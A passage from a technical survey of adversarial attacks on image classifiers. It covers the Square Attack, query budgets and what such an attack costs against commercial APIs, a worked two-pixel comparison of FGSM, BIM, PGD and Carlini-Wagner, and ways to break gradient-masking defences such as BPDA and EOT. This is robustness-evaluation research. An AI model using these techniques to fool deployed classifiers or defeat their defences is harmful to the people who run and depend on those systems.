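| Square | One per channel | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
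| Square | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the changed pixels into a square reduces the average number of queries the most, from 401 to 153. Using one sign per channel then lowers it to 73. The stripes mainly help with easy images. Compared with random noise, they lower the median from 26 to 11 but the average only from 91 to 73.

The row for rectangles is less informative because the experiment drew each rectangle's two sides at random, so the area varied as well as the shape. Some of the difference between 93 and 73 queries may come from the varying size. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since ten runs of the standard attack with different random seeds averaged 72 queries with a standard deviation of 2.

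The attack does not need careful tuning. For starting values of $p$ from 0.0125 to 0.4, the average on ResNet-50 stayed below 140 queries. Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, tried several squares per step, and using 16 raised the average from 78 queries to 194. Two other schedules for shrinking the squares gave averages of 74 and 92, so the original schedule is not optimal but has little room for improvement.

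### How many queries does it save?

The main comparison used 1,000 ImageNet images, a perturbation budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. These results are for untargeted attacks on Inception v3, the hardest to fool of the three networks tested. DFO is an evolutionary attack that changes a fixed grid of tiles.

| Attack | Failure rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
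| Bandits | 3.4% | 957 | 218 |
| Parsimonious | 1.5% | 722 | 237 |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 |
| DFO (diagonal version) | 2.3% | 424 | 20 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |

The averages include only successful attacks, which puts the Square Attack at a disadvantage because its average includes difficult images on which the others failed. Bandits does better here than in its original paper because Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed a bug in its code. In Wang's later rerun, the Square Attack failed on 0.5% of images and averaged 217 queries, close to the original figures, while NES failed on 13.2% and averaged 1,763.

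On VGG-16-BN, another convolutional network, the median was one query, so in at least half of the successful attacks the random stripes fooled the model before the search began. A budget of 0.05 is almost 13 intensity levels, large enough to leave visible marks. Against Inception v3 at 4/255, the Square Attack failed on 5.4% of images and needed 1,013 queries on average, about five times as many as at 0.05.

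Targeted attacks also take more queries. On Inception v3 at $\epsilon = 0.05$, the Square Attack always succeeded within 100,000 queries but needed 4,584 on average. The results for the $\ell_2$ version are less convincing. With a perturbation budget of 5, it failed less often than Bandits in untargeted attacks (7.1% of images against 9.8%) but more often in targeted ones (33.5% against 24.5%).

### What the attack needs from the model

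An untargeted Square Attack needs only the top two class scores to compute the margin, because until it succeeds, the true class ranks first and the highest-scoring other class ranks second. A targeted attack needs the score of the target class, which may rank too low to be included if a service returns scores for only some of the top classes. Google Cloud Vision did this in 2018, according to Ilyas and colleagues.

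The precision of the scores can matter more than how many the service returns. If the model gives the true class a probability of 0.9999 and the service rounds to two decimals, the attacker sees 1.00 for that class and 0.00 for the others. Most squares will then leave the visible scores unchanged, so the attack will discard changes that helped.

A defender can also disturb the scores deliberately. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying the logits by a random positive factor, which never changes the predicted class but can mislead an attacker comparing two queries. Suppose a square improves the margin from −3 to −2. If the factor is 0.5 for the first query and 1 for the second, the attacker sees −1.5 and then −2, and rejects the square. Adding random noise to the input can have a similar effect when the noise changes the scores more than a typical square does.

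An attacker who knows about a defence may adapt to it, so testing it against only the standard attack can make it look better than it is. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) therefore modifies the Square Attack in four ways when it tests defences of this kind.

The number of queries matters because services can charge for them or limit them. In 2018, the image service Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. At that price, a typical untargeted Square Attack on Inception v3 would cost about 50 cents, and an attack with a million queries would cost $2,400.

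The attack also relies on the structure of images. Squares work because neighbouring pixels are related and the model processes them as neighbours. In a table of unrelated measurements, adjacent columns have no such relationship. The ablation suggests that the attack would need more queries on such data, since it needed more than four times as many when it used scattered pixels instead of squares.

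### Vision transformers

Vision transformers cut the image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to combine information from all of them, rather than sliding small filters over the image. The filter argument and the striped start were both designed for convolutional networks, so one might expect the attack to do worse on transformers.

Krone and colleagues tested the Square Attack on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, at $\epsilon = 0.05$. It succeeded on 99.9% of 1,000 ImageNet images with an average of 204 queries, compared with 99.6% and 221 queries on Inception v3. But it had fewer quick successes on the transformer, where the median was 102 queries, compared with 31 on Inception v3. Krone and colleagues attribute this to the striped start. Their explanation fits the ablation on ResNet-50, where the stripes mainly lowered the median, but the researchers did not test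 the transformer with a different start.

*BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of attacks without gradient access, also found that ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T were harder to attack than older networks such as ResNet-50 for most methods. Because ConvNeXt-T is a modern convolutional network, the transformer design cannot be the whole explanation. The benchmark suggests that the newer models are harder to attack because their decision boundaries are smoother and less fragmented.

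### Stronger score-based attacks

RIBA, an attack by Krone and colleagues, is designed to get more information from each query than the Square Attack, which uses each result to accept or reject a square and then discards it. RIBA stores every perturbation with its score and trains a small network to predict the scores of new ones. It then uses that network's gradients to improve its next perturbation without querying the target model.

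On a CIFAR-10 model at 8/255, RIBA needed 107 queries on average and the Square Attack 147. The results on ImageNet were mixed:

| Model | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| Inception v3 | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16 | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| ViT-B/16 | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

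RIBA needed fewer queries than the Square Attack on difficult images, averaging 2,069 against 2,779 on the hardest 5% for each attack on Inception v3. It can also send several perturbations to the model at once, because they do not depend on one another. On CIFAR-10, batches of eight reduced separate calls to the model from 107 to 24, although total queries rose.

Attackers can save more queries if they have a surrogate, a similar model whose gradients they can compute. BlackboxBench ranks the Square Attack first among random-search methods, but it ranks MCG, which uses surrogates, first among all score-based attacks. *Dashed Line Defense* cites the benchmark when it calls the Square Attack the strongest score-based attack available, but this is true at most for attackers without a surrogate. Finding or training a surrogate takes extra work, which the query counts don't include.

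Other recent work changes either the random search or the space it searches. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) replaces the squares with regions that follow the content of the image. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) keeps the squares but chooses them with other optimisers, and reports better results with squares than with the search space it tried before. This agrees with the ablation, in which the shape of the changes made the largest difference. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) runs the Square Attack on the compressed internal representation of an image generator. The resulting images can look natural, but a small change to that representation can change some pixels by more than $\epsilon$.

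### When the service returns only labels

If the model returns only its predicted label, the Square Attack has almost nothing to guide its search. The label stays the same until the attack succeeds, so it doesn't show whether a new square helped or hurt.

An attacker can build a substitute for the missing score. The label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues starts from an image of the target class and moves towards the original. At each point, it adds random noise many times and records how highly the model still ranks the target class. If the target class stays highly ranked under most of the noise, the point is probably further from the decision boundary. Each estimate takes many queries, so the full attack needed a very large number. The table gives their results for targeted attacks on Inception v3 at $\epsilon = 0.05$.

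| What the model returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Later label-only attacks need far fewer queries. BlackboxBench stops untargeted ones after 10,000 queries and still reports steady improvement between 2017 and 2022. RayS is the best label-only random-search attack in the benchmark, and CISA, which again relies on a surrogate model, is the best label-only attack overall.

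The Square Attack uses only whether the latest square helped, so it can run without confidence scores. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) replaces the scores in the attack's accept-or-reject step with a binary comparison between images.

A query count also weights every query equally. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) studies attacks in which some queries use up more of the budget than others, and adapts existing methods to avoid those queries. One of these methods is SurFree, a label-only attack that looks for small $\ell_2$ perturbations. On the vision transformer ViT-B/32, with the cost parameter set to 100 and a total budget of 15,000, adapting SurFree reduced the median distance from 18.2 to 9.7.

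## How do the five attacks behave on one small problem?

With only two variables, the inner maximisation can be solved exactly, so it is possible to check each attack against the true answer. Take an image that consists of a single pixel, keep its blue value fixed, and let the attacker change red and green. Let $u$ and $v$ be the changes to red and green, measured in units of the budget. With a budget of 8 levels, $u = 1$ means 8 levels more red and $v = -1$ means 8 levels less green. The $\ell_\infty$ ball is the square in which both numbers lie between −1 and 1. Suppose that the model has two classes and that its margin is

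$$g(u,v) = -2 + u + 0.5v - 2uv.$$

At the original image the margin is −2, and the model gives the true class a probability of 88%. Raising red alone to the limit increases the margin to −1, and raising green alone increases it to −1.5, but raising both lowers it to −2.5 because of the product term. With two classes, the cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^g)$, which rises whenever $g$ does. Both surrogate losses therefore reach their maximums at the same image and have the same gradient signs, so the failures of FGSM, BIM and PGD below come from the search, not the choice of loss.

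For any fixed $v$, the margin is a straight line in $u$, so the best $u$ is at one end of its range. The same holds for $v$, which means that the maximum must be at a corner of the square:

| Corner $(u,v)$ | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,-1)$ | 0.5 | Misclassified |
| $(-1,1)$ | −0.5 | Correct |
| $(1,1)$ | −2.5 | Correct |
| $(-1,-1)$ | −5.5 | Correct |

Only one corner succeeds, and the region around it where the margin is positive covers less than 1% of the square. The corner $(-1,1)$ is a local maximum, since any small move within the square lowers the margin. On the straight line between it and the successful corner, the margin falls to about −2.03. Mądry and colleagues found the same shape in real networks, where the loss between two local maxima was highest at the ends and dipped in the middle.

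### FGSM and BIM

The gradient of the margin is

$$\nabla g = (1-2v,\; 0.5-2u).$$

The gradient of the margin at the original image is $(1, 0.5)$. Both entries are positive, so FGSM moves to $(1,1)$. The linear approximation predicts a margin of −0.5 there, but the true value is −2.5, and the model's confidence in the right answer rises from 88% to 92%. A different budget would not help, because FGSM would still move along the diagonal, where the margin never exceeds −1.72.

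BIM with steps of 0.3 starts in the same direction, then turns:

| Step | Point | Gradient there | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(0, 0)$ | $(1, 0.5)$ | −2.00 |
| 1 | $(0.3, 0.3)$ | $(0.4, -0.1)$ | −1.73 |
| 2 | $(0.6, 0)$ | $(1, -0.7)$ | −1.40 |
| 3 | $(0.9, -0.3)$ | $(1.6, -1.3)$ | −0.71 |
| 4 | $(1, -0.6)$ | $(2.2, -1.5)$ | −0.10 |
| 5 | $(1, -0.9)$ | $(2.8, -1.5)$ | 0.35 |
| 6 | $(1, -1)$ | $(3, -1.5)$ | 0.50 |

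After one step, the green entry of the gradient has changed sign. FGSM misses this change because it computes the gradient only once, at the starting point. In step 4, clipping brings $u$ back from 1.2 to 1. The attack succeeds at step 5 and reaches the true maximum at step 6.

The number of steps also matters. With the original settings of Kurakin and colleagues, 10 steps of one level each (0.125 here), BIM stops at $(1, -0.625)$ with a margin of −0.06. It ends one step short of succeeding because $v$ doesn't move at $(0.25, 0.25)$, where the green entry of the gradient is exactly zero.

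With a step size of 1, BIM never succeeds. It moves from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, where both gradient entries are negative, so it returns to $(0,0)$ and repeats the loop forever. Any step size above 0.5 and up to 1 produces a similar loop.

Here both signs flip at every step. In a loop that Doldo and colleagues recorded on a CIFAR-10 model, successive sign vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.7, so only about 15% of the signs flipped each time. They also saw no loops in the interior of the ball, and suspect that this is because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its boundary, unlike the area of a two-dimensional square.

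Two of the alternatives to plain sign steps escape this loop. A raw gradient step of size 1 goes to $(1, 0.5)$, because the margin initially rises half as fast with green as with red. The next step reaches $(1,-1)$. Auto-PGD, started from the original image with its usual first step of $2\epsilon$, also jumps to $(1,1)$. Its momentum then prevents an exact return, and it passes through $(-0.25,-0.25)$, $(0.375,0.375)$ and $(1,-0.5)$ before reaching $(1,-1)$ at the fifth step. One example cannot show that either rule is better in general.

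### PGD and its restarts

Suppose PGD starts at $(-0.8, 0.8)$, again with steps of 0.3. The gradient there is $(-0.6, 2.1)$, so the first step goes to $(-1.1, 1.1)$ and the projection returns it to $(-1,1)$. At that corner the gradient points out of the square in both coordinates, so every later step ends there too. PGD stops with a margin of −0.5, although an adversarial example exists.

On this problem the loss is flat after one step, so more iterations would change nothing. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, the loss levelled off before the twentieth step, which the paper takes as a sign that 20 steps come close to convergence. That is reasonable in a study of single paths, but a flat loss does not show that an attack has found the best point in the ball.

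How often does a random start fail? If the steps are very small, PGD ends at the wrong corner whenever $v$ exceeds $u$ by more than 0.25 at the start, which is true of 38% of the square. With steps of 0.3 the outcome is slightly worse:

- 55% of starting points lead to $(1,-1)$ and succeed.
- 32% lead to $(-1,1)$.
- 13% lead to a loop near the middle, such as the one between $(0.1, 0.35)$ and $(0.4, 0.65)$.

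A single run therefore fails 45% of the time, but five independent runs all fail only about 2% of the time. Restarting doesn't help BIM, because it always starts from the original input. That starting point works here, but it could just as easily have failed with a slightly different margin function.

The calculation also holds only if the successful region is easy to reach. If only one starting point in 10,000 led to success, five restarts would hardly help, and a tester could not tell this from the five failed runs.

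### Carlini-Wagner

The $\ell_2$ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack ignores the square and minimises

$$u^2 + v^2 + c\,\max\{-g(u,v),\,0\}.$$

As long as the margin is negative, setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$u = \frac{c(2-c)}{4(1-c^2)}, \qquad v = \frac{c(1-2c)}{4(1-c^2)}.$$

For $c = 0.8$ this is $(0.667, -0.333)$, where the margin is about −1.06, so the attack fails. For $c = 0.9$ the formula gives a point well past the decision boundary, where the penalty is zero and the formula no longer applies. The minimum is then on the boundary, at about $(1.006, -0.657)$, with a length of 1.20. The attack starts to succeed at a $c$ of about 0.87, which the binary search over $c$ has to find.

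With $c = 0.9$, descent from $(-0.8, 0.8)$, the starting point that trapped PGD, still ends at the closest adversarial example. This is because the objective is convex for every $c$ below 1, where the distance term curves upwards more strongly than the product term curves down. With $c = 5$, the same descent goes to the wrong side and settles near $(-0.88, 1.28)$, a perturbation of length 1.55. Carlini and Wagner keep $c$ small to try to avoid poor results like this.

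The best $\ell_2$ perturbation lies just outside the $\ell_\infty$ ball, since 1.006 is larger than 1, but the ball does contain other adversarial examples. The closest one in the $\ell_\infty$ norm is at about $(0.883, -0.883)$. It needs only 7.1 levels per channel but has a larger $\ell_2$ length, 1.25. An evaluator who only checked whether the best $\ell_2$ perturbation fits the $\ell_\infty$ budget might wrongly conclude that the model is safe at 8 levels.

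Rounding the $\ell_2$ attack's answer to whole levels makes the attack fail. The answer changes red by +8.05 levels and green by −5.26, which round to +8 and −5. The margin is then −0.06, so the model classifies the image correctly. Taking away one more level of green gives +8 and −6, with a margin of +0.125, so the attack succeeds again. This repaired image happens to fit inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball, but the $\ell_2$ attack doesn't guarantee that.

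### The Square Attack

On a one-pixel image, every square covers the whole image. The attack chooses a sign for each channel at random, so each query tests one of the four corners, regardless of which it tested before. Each query has a one-in-four chance of success, so the attack needs four queries on average, and the first ten queries all fail only 5.6% of the time.

A random point anywhere in the ball would succeed less than 1% of the time, so testing only corners improves the odds by a factor of more than 30. Redrawing both channels together also lets the attack leave $(-1,1)$, where a search that flipped one sign at a time would get stuck because both neighbouring corners have lower margins.

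This ease disappears when the input has thousands of values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and so about $10^{925}$ corners. Many of them may succeed, so the number of corners alone doesn't determine a random guess's chance of success, but that chance can be tiny. For example, if the score is linear and all its weights have the same magnitude, an attacker needs three quarters of the signs to be right to get half of the largest possible rise. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, a random corner achieves this with a probability below $10^{-166}$.

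On a real image, the Square Attack therefore can't rely on finding a successful corner by chance and has to build on partial gains. As the squares shrink, each query changes less of the image, and the attack loses the ability to jump from one local maximum to a distant one.

### What each attack costs per input

FGSM needs one gradient per image. BIM needs one per step, or 10 at a budget of 8 levels with the original settings. PGD needs one per step in each restart. The heaviest PGD test that Mądry and colleagues ran on MNIST used 100 steps and 20 restarts, or up to 2,000 gradients per image. It left 89.3% of images correctly classified, only 3.9 points fewer than a single run of 40 steps, and took up to 50 times as much computation.

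Evaluators often use longer runs. Doldo and colleagues note that researchers have long recommended at least 1,000 steps, and that a 1,000-step evaluation of the ImageNet test set takes about as many passes as 100 epochs of training. They cut the average to 24–70 steps per image on eight of their twelve models by stopping each run at the first success or the first loop. On the other four models, the average was still 375–523 steps.

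The Carlini-Wagner attack needs by far the most computation of the five. In their comparison of objectives, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 searches over $c$ with 10,000 Adam steps each, or 200,000 gradients for one image and one target class. Trying all nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10 this way would take 1.8 million gradients. Much of this computation was a precaution, since Adam came within 5% of the optimum in its first 1,000 steps 92% of the time. The limit in *AttackBench* allows about 1,000 gradient steps in total, or 0.5% of the 200,000 that Carlini and Wagner used.

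Even so, none of Carlini and Wagner's attacks took more than a few minutes per image. That wouldn't hinder an attacker with one image to alter, but it matters more when evaluating a model on 10,000 test images.

The Square Attack needs only forward passes. In AutoAttack, Croce and Hein give it one run of 5,000 queries, while Auto-PGD gets 100 steps with cross-entropy and another 100 for each of nine target classes. They keep the square-size schedule designed for 10,000 queries, so the run ends before the last two reductions. On a CIFAR-10 image, the squares start at 80% of the area and stop shrinking at 4 × 4 pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues used far more queries on two robust MNIST models, allowing 20,000 queries and 50 restarts, or a million queries for each image that survived.

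The number of forward and backward passes is a better guide to how much computation an attack needs than its running time. In the $\ell_\infty$ tests of *AttackBench* on CIFAR-10, one library's BIM and another's PGD made almost the same number of passes, about 1,000 forward and 990 backward, but BIM took 692 seconds and PGD took 282. Both attacks do the same work at each step, so most of the difference must come from the software.

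The table sets the five attacks side by side. The costs are for the published settings described above, not fixed properties of the methods.

| Attack | Access | Problem solved | Surrogate loss | Settings to choose | Typical failure | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Gradients | Highest loss within $\epsilon$ | Cross-entropy | $\epsilon$ | The loss curves within the single step | 1 gradient |
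| BIM | Gradients | Highest loss within $\epsilon$ | Cross-entropy | $\epsilon$, step size, number of steps | Its one path ends at a poor maximum, loops or stops early | 10 gradients at 8 levels |
| PGD | Gradients | Highest loss within $\epsilon$ | Cross-entropy or margin | $\epsilon$, step size, number of steps, restarts | Every start leads to a poor maximum or a loop | 20 gradients (CIFAR-10) to 2,000 (MNIST) |
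| Carlini-Wagner | Gradients | Smallest change that succeeds | Clipped logit difference | Norm, search over $c$, number of steps, starting points, $\kappa$ | A poor $c$ or too few steps give no success or too large a change | 200,000 gradients per target class |
| Square | Class scores | Highest margin within $\epsilon$ | Margin, or cross-entropy if targeted | $\epsilon$, first square size, query limit | The queries run out first | Up to 5,000 queries in AutoAttack |

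## Why do gradient-based attacks miss adversarial inputs that exist?

In the two-variable problem, every gradient was correct, and the attacks failed because of where they started or how far they stepped. On some real models, attacks fail because the gradient is zero or random, or points in an unhelpful direction, even though adversarial inputs lie well inside the ball. This is called gradient masking, and it can make a fragile model score as high under PGD as a robust one.

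Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, sorted the ways in which defences break gradients into three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step without a derivative or is numerically unstable. This kind also includes gradients that exist but do not lead to a high loss.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run, because the defence makes random choices.
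- Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a defence that runs its own optimisation loop on each image before classifying it.

A saturated softmax is a numerical problem, and the simplest case to work through.

### How confidence makes the gradient vanish

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla z_i = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,(\nabla z_i - \nabla z_y).$$

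The second form follows because the wrong-class probabilities add up to $1-p_y$. As the model's confidence $p_y$ approaches 1, all these probabilities approach zero and so does the gradient, however steeply the logits change. With two classes, the factor multiplying the gradient of the margin is 0.12 when the true class's logit leads by 2, 0.000045 when it leads by 10, and about $10^{-48}$ when it leads by 110.

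In exact arithmetic, a very small gradient would not matter to an $\ell_\infty$ attack, because the sign step ignores the gradient's length. But computers usually store gradients as 32-bit numbers, the smallest positive one being about $1.4\times10^{-45}$, and anything much smaller becomes zero. The sign of zero is zero, so BIM stays at the original image for all its steps, and PGD stays at its random starting point if the gradient is zero there too.

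A milder problem occurs at smaller leads. When the true class leads by more than about 17 logits, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1, so the term with $\nabla z_y$ drops out while the wrong-class terms remain. The attack then optimizes only for raising the wrong logits, not for lowering the true one.

Multiplying all the logits by a large number is enough to make the gradient vanish. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. Its cross-entropy gradient was zero at almost every colour value, and Auto-PGD with that loss left 79.67% of images correctly classified, compared with 81.30% without an attack. Dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective. Auto-PGD left 41.16% of images correctly classified when it used a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits.

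### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of saturation is defensive distillation, a defence that Papernot's group proposed. It works as follows.

1. Train a network whose softmax divides the logits by a temperature $T$, so that it outputs $\mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$.
2. Run this network on the training images and record its probabilities as soft labels. An image of a 7 might get 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
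3. Train a second network on the soft labels, again at temperature $T$.
4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

Soft labels were meant to reduce overfitting and remove the blind spots where adversarial examples were thought to lie. Early results looked excellent, as the success rate of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%.

The cause is the temperature $T$ used in defensive distillation. During training, the softmax divides the logits by $T$, so the network learns logits about $T$ times larger to fit confident labels. The logits stay large when the division is removed after training. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured this on MNIST at $T = 100$. The mean $\ell_1$ norm of the logits was 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on the distilled one. If a gap of 3 between the top two logits grows by the same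 factor, it becomes about 250, which is far more than enough for the cross-entropy gradient to round to zero.

The attack in the original evaluation changes a few pixels at a time. When it used the softmax output, it failed because the gradients vanish, as described above. Gradients of the logits don't vanish, but the attack weighted all logits equally. It could therefore reject a useful pixel because changing that pixel also raised another class's logit from −40 to −20, even though that class's probability stayed practically zero. Larger logits made such mistakes worse.

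Carlini and Wagner fixed the attack by dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax and following the gradient of the resulting probabilities. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels. On the distilled network, the modified attack reached its target class on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels. The comparison isn't quite fair, since they had tuned the modifications for the distilled network, but the results give no sign that distillation helped.

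The full Carlini-Wagner attack doesn't need the temperature, because its logit difference never passes through the softmax and the search over $c$ compensates for the larger scale of the logits. Carlini and Wagner reported that all three versions of the attack succeeded on 100% of images against distilled networks.

### Saturation without any defence

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found the same failure in undefended models. Its classifiers decide from a 40 × 50 pixel image whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a US ballot. The task is so easy that the networks become almost perfectly confident. For a ResNet-20 trained on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, the gradient at PGD's first step was exactly zero on all 1,000 clear images tested. This never happened with a linear classifier trained on the same data.

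The gradient of a smaller convolutional network was zero on all 500 filled bubbles but on none of the 500 empty ones, although the network's average confidence rounded to 1 in both groups. On the empty bubbles, the wrong class still had an average probability of about $10^{-21}$, which floating-point numbers can represent. So the gradient can be nonzero even when the displayed confidence is 100%.

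Mahmood and colleagues trace the zero gradients to 32-bit arithmetic and to a faster, less precise number format that graphics processors use for convolutions. They got their attacks working by changing the loss.

### Cross-entropy, margin and DLR

Croce and Hein wanted a loss that depends only on what determines the model's decision. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the decision, and neither does multiplying every logit by the same positive number. Their difference of logits ratio, or DLR, ignores both:

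$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ is the highest logit and $z_{\pi_3}$ the third highest. The numerator is the margin. A constant added to all logits cancels in both differences, and a common factor cancels in the ratio. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 with the first class true, DLR is −1/2. For 200, 100 and 0 it is still −1/2, while the margin has gone from −1 to −100.

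The denominator uses the third logit because the second would be useless. While the model is right, the true class is first and its strongest rival second, so dividing by their difference would give −1 everywhere and leave nothing to climb. The targeted version has the same difficulty if the target happens to rank third, so it averages two logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac12(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}.$$

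The first formula needs at least three classes and the second needs at least four. Ballot bubbles have only two classes, filled and empty, so Mahmood and colleagues had to modify DLR. They describe the result as an untargeted version of the Carlini-Wagner loss.

Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, with each loss on the same 43 models:

| Loss | Effect of multiplying all logits by 100 | Average accuracy left |
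|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Gradient may round to zero | 54.00% |
| Margin | Loss grows 100 times | 49.46% |
| DLR | None | 48.53% |

Much of the gap between cross-entropy and the other two losses comes from a few very large failures. When a loss fails by 89 points on one model, as in an example below, the average over 43 models shifts by 2 points.

The case for DLR over the margin is weaker. With the best version of ordinary PGD, the two averaged 50.47% and 50.42%, so DLR's advantage appears only with Auto-PGD. Results on single models are better evidence for DLR, since the margin was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better. Scale is unlikely to explain most of that gap, because sign steps ignore it. DLR's denominator also changes the gradient's direction, by favouring points where the top two classes are close and the third is far behind.

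### Steps without a derivative

Some defences process the image in a way that has no useful derivative, for example by rounding. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, as does every other value above 0.6 and up to 0.7. A small change in the value usually leaves the code unchanged, so the derivative is zero except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. Rounding has the same effect in networks that store their weights and activations with few bits, as *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) points out.

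Athalye and colleagues get around such steps with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, so that the scores are correct, and substitutes a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. If a preprocessing step $g$ returns nearly the image it received, the identity function will do:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x = g(x)}.$$

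Using the approximation only on the backward pass makes each step slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. Using it on the forward pass as well works much worse or not at all, because the attack then targets a different model.

On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy against an attack its designers built for it, but BPDA reduced this to 0%. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, accuracy was 80% against the designers' attack and 30% against BPDA, which is lower than adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The designers had trained the model against their own weak attack, so it learned to resist only that attack.

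### Randomness

A defence can also resize the image at random, add noise or switch off random neurons. The gradient from one run then describes one random version of the model, and the next prediction comes from another. Athalye and colleagues attack the average instead, with a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). For random transformations $t$,

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \;\approx\; \frac1k \sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_j(x)).$$

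The attacker draws $k$ transformations at each step and averages their gradients. This takes $k$ times as much computation and reduces the random error by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. Ten draws were enough to reduce the accuracy of a defence that drops neurons at random to 0%, with a perturbation limit of 0.031.

Another defence enlarged each 299-pixel-wide ImageNet picture to a random size below 331 and padded it to 331 at a random position, which allows 12,528 combinations. Its designers' strongest attack used a small fixed set of these, and they called attacking a larger set computationally impossible. Their attack fitted its perturbation too closely to the small set and left the model with 32.8% accuracy. An attack that drew new random combinations at every step reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when an image counted as broken only if the model got it wrong in all ten trials. The attacker doesn't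 have to try every combination, because a random sample estimates the average over all of them well enough.

### A surface too rough for small steps

A gradient can be exact and still useless if it changes too quickly from place to place. Take a loss that depends on one number,

$$L(\delta) = \delta + 0.001\,\sin(10{,}000\,\delta).$$

This loss rises steadily across a ball of radius 0.03, apart from ripples of height 0.001. But its slope, $1 + 10\cos(10{,}000\,\delta)$, is negative at 47% of points, where a sign step goes the wrong way. The ripples barely affect a random search that jumps from one end of the ball to the other.

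On real models, enough restarts may still let PGD find adversarial inputs that a single run misses. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested two defences that add a penalty on the logits during training, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing. On MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.3$, one run of PGD left 62.4% of images correctly classified with clean logit pairing and 70.6% with logit squeezing. With 10,000 restarts, PGD left 4.1% and 5.0%. A single run of the Square Attack with up to 20,000 queries left 6.1% and 2.6%.

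Gradient attacks can miss adversarial inputs even when a model has no unusual components. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a fully differentiable model that consists of a CIFAR-10 classifier behind an ordinary convolutional front end. On a sample of images, one such model kept 90.8% accuracy under gradient attacks, although its true robust accuracy was below 20%.

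### No attack works on every model

Each case below compares an attack that failed with one that succeeded on the same model at the same budget. The first model is the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. The others, listed in the table by author, are CIFAR-10 classifiers attacked under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of about 8/255.

| Model | Attack that failed | Accuracy left | Attack that worked | Accuracy left |
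|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry et al., $\ell_2$ radius 2.5 | PGD, 100 restarts | 36.0% | Square | 2.4% |
| Pang et al. (2020) | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 89.48% | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 0.00% |
| Xiao et al. (2020) | FAB | 79.28% | Square | 20.44% |
| Chan et al. (2020) | Square | 71.43% | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 0.53% |
| JEM-10, randomised | Square | 79.32% | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 11.69% |

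The MNIST network had been trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3, but this test instead limited the $\ell_2$ norm of the change to 2.5. PGD reduced accuracy to 69.2% with one start, 51.3% with ten and 36.0% with a hundred, while the Square Attack needed only one run. Avoiding gradients was not enough by itself, since SignHunter, another score-based attack, left accuracy at 94.9%. SignHunter changes every pixel by the same amount, and with 784 pixels the $\ell_2$ budget allows only 0.09 each, well within what the network had been trained to resist.

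On Pang and colleagues' model, the same algorithm went from complete failure to complete success when only the loss and its targeting changed. The published evaluation had given 31.4%. FAB failed on every image that Xiao and colleagues' model classified correctly.

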